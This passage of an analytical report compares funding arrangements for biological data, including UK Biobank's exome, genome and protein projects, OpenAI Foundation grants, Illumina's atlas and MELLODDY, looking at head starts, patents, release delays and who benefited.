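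In January 2018, five more companies (AbbVie, Alnylam, AstraZeneca, Biogen and Pfizer) each promised $10 million so that Regeneron could finish sequencing by the end of 2019 (Regeneron, 2018). Takeda and Bristol Myers Squibb later paid the same amount, according to Pfizer. The seven contributions total $70 million. Fierce Biotech's *Big biopharmas unite to sequence 500,000 exomes* put the full cost at about $100 million.

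In return, the funders could use the data for six to twelve months before other researchers could, as Fox Business' *Rivals Help Fund Regeneron's Gene-Sequencing Effort* reported. They also promised to publish all their significant findings. UK Biobank lets researchers keep the rights to inventions they make with its data, so a funder could patent a drug it discovered using the exomes.

Regeneron soon used its early access to find a drug target. In July 2021 its scientists and their collaborators reported in *Science* that people with one inactive copy of a gene called GPR75 weighed about 5 kilograms less on average than other people. Of the roughly 640,000 exomes in the study, about 430,000 came from UK Biobank, when outside researchers could use only 200,000 of the biobank's exomes. Later that month Regeneron and AstraZeneca, another of the funders, agreed to develop drugs that block the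 gene's protein.

The funders also made analyses of the data public. AstraZeneca put its analysis of which genes are linked to which diseases on a free website, and AbbVie, Biogen and Pfizer helped the Broad Institute build a similar one. A small university group that could not afford to analyse 400,000 exomes can look up a gene on either site in seconds.

UK Biobank released the first 50,000 exomes to outside researchers in March 2019, after what Cambridge Network described as a brief exclusive period for Regeneron and GSK. UK Biobank said that by September more than 100 research projects were using them.

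### UK Biobank's whole genomes

The exome leaves out about 98% of a person's DNA, including the stretches that control when genes are active. In September 2019 UK Biobank began a £200 million project to read the rest (UK government, *World's largest genetics project to tackle deadly diseases launches*, 2019). Amgen, AstraZeneca, GSK and Johnson & Johnson contributed £25 million each, and the government's research agency and the Wellcome Trust contributed £50 million each. The government had already spent another £30 million on a trial run with 50,000 volunteers.

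For the first nine months, only the four companies had access to the data. BioPharma Dive described their contribution as about $120 million "for exclusive access" to it. Biohub's commercial funders could also be described as paying for exclusive access, although Biohub calls their contribution an investment.

According to the Wellcome Sanger Institute's *World's largest genetic project opens the door to new era*, the laboratories sequenced the last genome in early 2022, and the companies began their research in February 2023, after the data had been checked. Other researchers got the data on 30 November 2023. The companies therefore had the nine-month head start they had agreed, which was shorter than the time spent on checking.

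The companies planned to publish summaries of the links they found between genes and diseases. Scientists at deCODE, Amgen's Icelandic subsidiary, had already described the first 150,000 genomes in *Nature* in 2022. In 2025, the consortium described about 490,000 genomes in *Nature* and catalogued roughly 1.5 billion variants.

### UK Biobank's proteins and Isomorphic Labs

The third project measures proteins in the volunteers' blood, which can change as a disease develops. Thirteen companies paid for a pilot. According to UK Biobank, they expected the measurements to take nine to fifteen months and then to have nine months of exclusive use. In October 2023 the charity released data on nearly 3,000 proteins from 54,000 volunteers.

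The pilot led to a *Nature* paper that reported more than 14,000 links between common genetic variants and protein levels, over 80% of them new. Other scientists had cited the paper more than 400 times by January 2025, when UK Biobank announced a much larger study. Fourteen companies are paying to measure up to 5,400 proteins in 300,000 samples. They again get nine months, and they must return their results to UK Biobank for others to use.

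Isomorphic Labs is one of the fourteen, and so is Calico, another Alphabet company. Isomorphic had accepted a nine-month head start shared with 13 other companies about 21 months before it joined the Virtual Biology Initiative. Several of those companies, including Pfizer, Roche and Novo Nordisk, compete with it directly in drug discovery. A head start evidently still has some value when many companies share it, though UK Biobank's announcement doesn't give the price, which may have been low enough to make up for the sharing.

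Eight of the fourteen members had bought such access before by helping to pay for the exomes or the whole genomes, and AstraZeneca and GSK had helped pay for both. The eight would probably not have signed up again if they had thought the earlier deals were a waste of money.

### Grants from the OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation pays for public data through grants. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for an initial group of nonprofits and universities. It gives the usual reason for funding public goods, that no single institution has enough incentive to pay for them.

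The largest grant with a known amount is $40 million from the OpenAI foundation to the University of North Carolina, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026). The grant supports research on personalised cancer vaccines, which train a patient's immune system to recognise protein fragments on the surface of the tumour. Doctors currently predict those fragments from the tumour's DNA. The university will measure them directly in hundreds of tumours, test how strongly the immune system reacts to each fragment, and publish the data without the patients' names.

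OpenADMET, another recipient, will produce open data on how the body absorbs and distributes small molecules, and will hold prediction contests like those Arc runs for cells. A third, CTD Commons, will try to acquire the regulatory files of abandoned drugs and make them available to everyone. Companies rarely publish these files, which could help others avoid repeating a failure.

The foundation promises data "made broadly available to researchers", and none of these three grants lets OpenAI use the data first. Patent rights will depend on each grant's terms. The foundation may benefit indirectly because it owns a large stake in OpenAI, which can train on public data like anyone else.

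Academic laboratories can be slow to publish, so the data may not reach the public any sooner than Biohub's. The advantage is that OpenAI's competitors will get the data as soon as OpenAI does. For the same reason, a foundation can't use this arrangement to attract a company that wants something in return.

### Private laboratories and Illumina's atlas

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has built its own biology laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its head of life sciences told Reuters that, like most biotechnology companies, it does some experiments in-house and pays outside partners for others, and that it could do some things much faster itself (Geo News, *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug programme*, 2026). A private laboratory also lets a company choose its experiments without negotiating with rivals.

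Anthropic decides what to publish and can patent what it finds. In September 2026 it described an enzyme system of unknown function that Claude agents had found in DNA databases (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). It has also started its own drug programmes, including some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy, and works with six outside organisations, including Bristol Myers Squibb, according to its *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026). Other companies are doing similar things. Danaher, which makes laboratory equipment, plans to open an AI-run antibody laboratory in early 2027, 朱 reports.

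Illumina's Billion Cell Atlas, a private collection of perturbation data, is closer to what Biohub wants to build. Illumina launched it in January 2026 with AstraZeneca, Merck and Eli Lilly as founding participants, and has since added Formation Bio and two other companies that use AI to find drugs. The atlas already drew on 150 million cells at its launch, according to pharmaphorum's *JPM*, a report from a healthcare conference in San Francisco. Illumina plans to reach 5 billion cells within three years. At ten cents per cell, the $300 million from Meta, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs might buy Biohub 3 billion.

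Outsiders who want the atlas have to contact Illumina's business development office. The atlas helped Illumina win Arc's 2026 contest, so the members probably have access to some of the most useful perturbation data. The amount they pay is not public.

Two other equipment makers, 10x Genomics and Illumina's competitor Ultima Genomics, lowered their prices for a public project of the same size, the earlier Billion Cells Project, according to Biohub's *CZI launches Billion Cells Project with 10x Genomics, Ultima Genomics*. Both strategies can help sell more machines, but only the public project makes its data available to everyone.

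Biohub could find it harder to bring in drug companies because AstraZeneca, Merck and Lilly already have early access to similar data through the private atlas. Getting Biohub's data a year early would help them most with tissues, images and cell types that the atlas lacks.

### A common model trained on separate data

Companies can also learn from one another's data without revealing it to anyone. Ten drug companies, including AstraZeneca, GSK, Novartis and Bayer, tried this between 2019 and 2022 in a project called MELLODDY. Each company had decades of private records of how molecules behaved in laboratory tests. The project had a budget of about €18 million, partly from the European Union.

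They used federated learning, which let them train a neural network together without exchanging their data. Each company trained a copy of the network on its own records, then sent the changes in the network's settings to a central computer. The companies masked these changes so that the computer could read only their sum. The computer used the sum to improve the network and sent the new version to all ten companies, which repeated the process many times. Each company kept the last layer of its network private because that layer would have revealed which tests it ran.

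The network learned from more than 20 million molecules. At the end of the project, the partners reported that it sorted active molecules from inactive ones about 4% better than the models they had trained alone, and could make confident predictions about a somewhat wider range of molecules. These are modest gains for so much data, perhaps because each company already had a lot of its own.

Federated learning suits companies that already own valuable data and won't publish them. It would be less useful for cell biology now, because most of the measurements Biohub wants don't exist yet. The public also doesn't get the data, and usually doesn't get the model either.

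### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who paid | Who saw the data first | Patents | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNP Consortium | 13 companies and the Wellcome Trust, over $50 million | Everyone at once | None on the SNPs | 1.8 million SNPs |
| Structural Genomics Consortium | Drug companies, governments and charities | Everyone at once | None by the consortium | 1,195 protein structures by 2013 |
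| UK Biobank exomes | Regeneron, GSK and seven other companies, about $100 million | Funders, for 6–12 months | Users can patent inventions | Complete in 2022; GPR75 as a target for obesity drugs |
| UK Biobank whole genomes | Four companies, £100 million; government and the Wellcome Trust, £100 million | The four companies, for 9 months | Users can patent inventions | About 490,000 genomes |
| UK Biobank proteins | 13 companies for the pilot, 14 for the main study | Funders, for 9 months | Users can patent inventions | Over 14,000 genetic links from the pilot |
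| OpenAI Foundation grants | The foundation, over $125 million | No head start in the grants described above | Depend on the grant | Too early |
| Anthropic's laboratory | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic can patent inventions | An enzyme system of unknown function |
| Illumina's atlas | Illumina and its members, amount not public | Members; others must negotiate | Depend on private contracts | First place in Arc's 2026 contest |
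| MELLODDY | Ten companies and the EU, about €18 million | Each company saw only its own | Each company keeps its own | Slightly better predictions |
| Virtual Biology Initiative | Three companies, $300 million of $1.8 billion | Commercial funders, reportedly for a year | Terms not public | No company-funded data yet |

### Whether head starts brought in extra money

Companies have paid more when they got a head start. A member of the SNP Consortium paid about $3 million, most exome funders paid $10 million and a whole-genome funder paid about $30 million. If Biohub's commercial funders split their contribution equally, each would pay $100 million. But the projects differ in size, date and subject, so these four cases can't show that the head start caused the larger payments.

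In the exome project, the extra money mainly sped up the work. Regeneron already planned to sequence all 500,000 volunteers by 2022, and UK Biobank said the new funders would make the data available three years early. The whole-genome project, by contrast, might not have been fully funded without the companies. Before the four companies joined, the government had paid for only 50,000 genomes. The government and the Wellcome Trust would have had to double their contributions to sequence the rest without company money.

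Some companies waited for others to pay. Pfizer and Regeneron had helped to fund the exomes but did not join the whole-genome consortium, and from November 2023 they could apply to use the genomes like any other researcher. Companies could therefore get access without funding the sequencing, but four still thought nine months of early access was worth £25 million each.

Biohub might not have been able to settle for a nine-month head start. UK Biobank had samples and health information that no company could reproduce, because its volunteers had been providing them for more than a decade. A company can order a screen of common cell lines from a contractor, so Biohub has less bargaining power over that kind of data. It has more with rare tissues and new microscopes, and could reasonably offer a shorter head start there.

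Biohub could also try the Structural Genomics Consortium's approach. If a company cares more about which cells Biohub measures than about seeing the data first, Biohub could offer it influence over that choice without early access to the data.

### Whether the data came out on time

UK Biobank kept its promises to publish but repeatedly missed its dates.

| Data | Promised public release | Actual or current date |
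|---|---|---|
| All exomes | End of 2020 | July 2022 |
| First whole genomes | About February 2021, for 125,000 | November 2021, for 200,000 |
| Remaining 300,000 whole genomes | Early 2023 | 30 November 2023 |
| Proteins, main study | In stages from 2026 | First 150,000 volunteers in 2027 |

UK Biobank made its promise about the remaining genomes when it released the first 200,000. The new date for the proteins comes from its *Upcoming data*, which warns that dates may change. The exomes were about 19 months late. UK Biobank finished releasing them in 2022, the year Regeneron had first planned to finish sequencing, so much of the promised time saving was lost for the last volunteers' exomes. Researchers who could work with 200,000 exomes still benefited, because they had those in October 2020.

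The pandemic probably explains some of these delays. Careful checking can also take a long time, as it did in the whole-genome project. About 21 months passed between the last genome and public access, and the head start accounted for only nine of them.

Biohub could easily face similar delays, since it is trying to combine new instruments, many laboratories and common formats. If its first company-funded dataset were delayed as long as the exomes were, a release expected in October 2028 would not come until May 2030. Biohub could set a final publication date in its contracts so that the public would not have to wait a full year after a late delivery.

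The SNP Consortium did much better, reaching more than four times its target by the end of 2001. Its task was simpler, because it used established sequencing methods and had no medical records to link. It also had a reason to hurry, because competitors could no longer patent a SNP once the consortium had published it.

### Who benefited

The companies that funded UK Biobank's projects got a useful head start, most clearly in Regeneron's work on GPR75. But finding a drug target is still a long way from having a medicine. These companies also had skilled geneticists and data from other sources, so the head start alone doesn't explain what they found.

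Outside researchers benefited on a much larger scale. By November 2023, more than 30,000 of them in over 90 countries had registered to use UK Biobank and had published more than 9,000 papers. Most of those papers used other measurements, such as brain scans and earlier genetic tests, but the company-funded data made the whole collection more useful by letting researchers compare a volunteer's genes, blood proteins and later illnesses.

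The loss to outsiders is harder to see. Francis Collins, who led the American side of the Human Genome Project, criticised Celera's offer to release its data every three months. *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of the project's data-sharing rules, quotes his warning that any delay "can result in wasted effort in research". A university team might spend most of a year on a question that a funder has already answered. To measure that loss at UK Biobank, an economist would have to compare genes or diseases whose data funders saw early with similar ones whose data everyone saw at the same time, as Williams did for Celera.

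UK Biobank reduces the loss by getting companies to share what they learn. The protein funders must return their results, and the exome funders promised to publish their significant findings. Biohub has not announced a similar requirement for Meta, Google DeepMind or Isomorphic Labs. If it required them to share corrected data, lists of failed experiments and summary results when their year ended, outsiders would have less work to repeat. The companies could still keep their models and drug candidates private.
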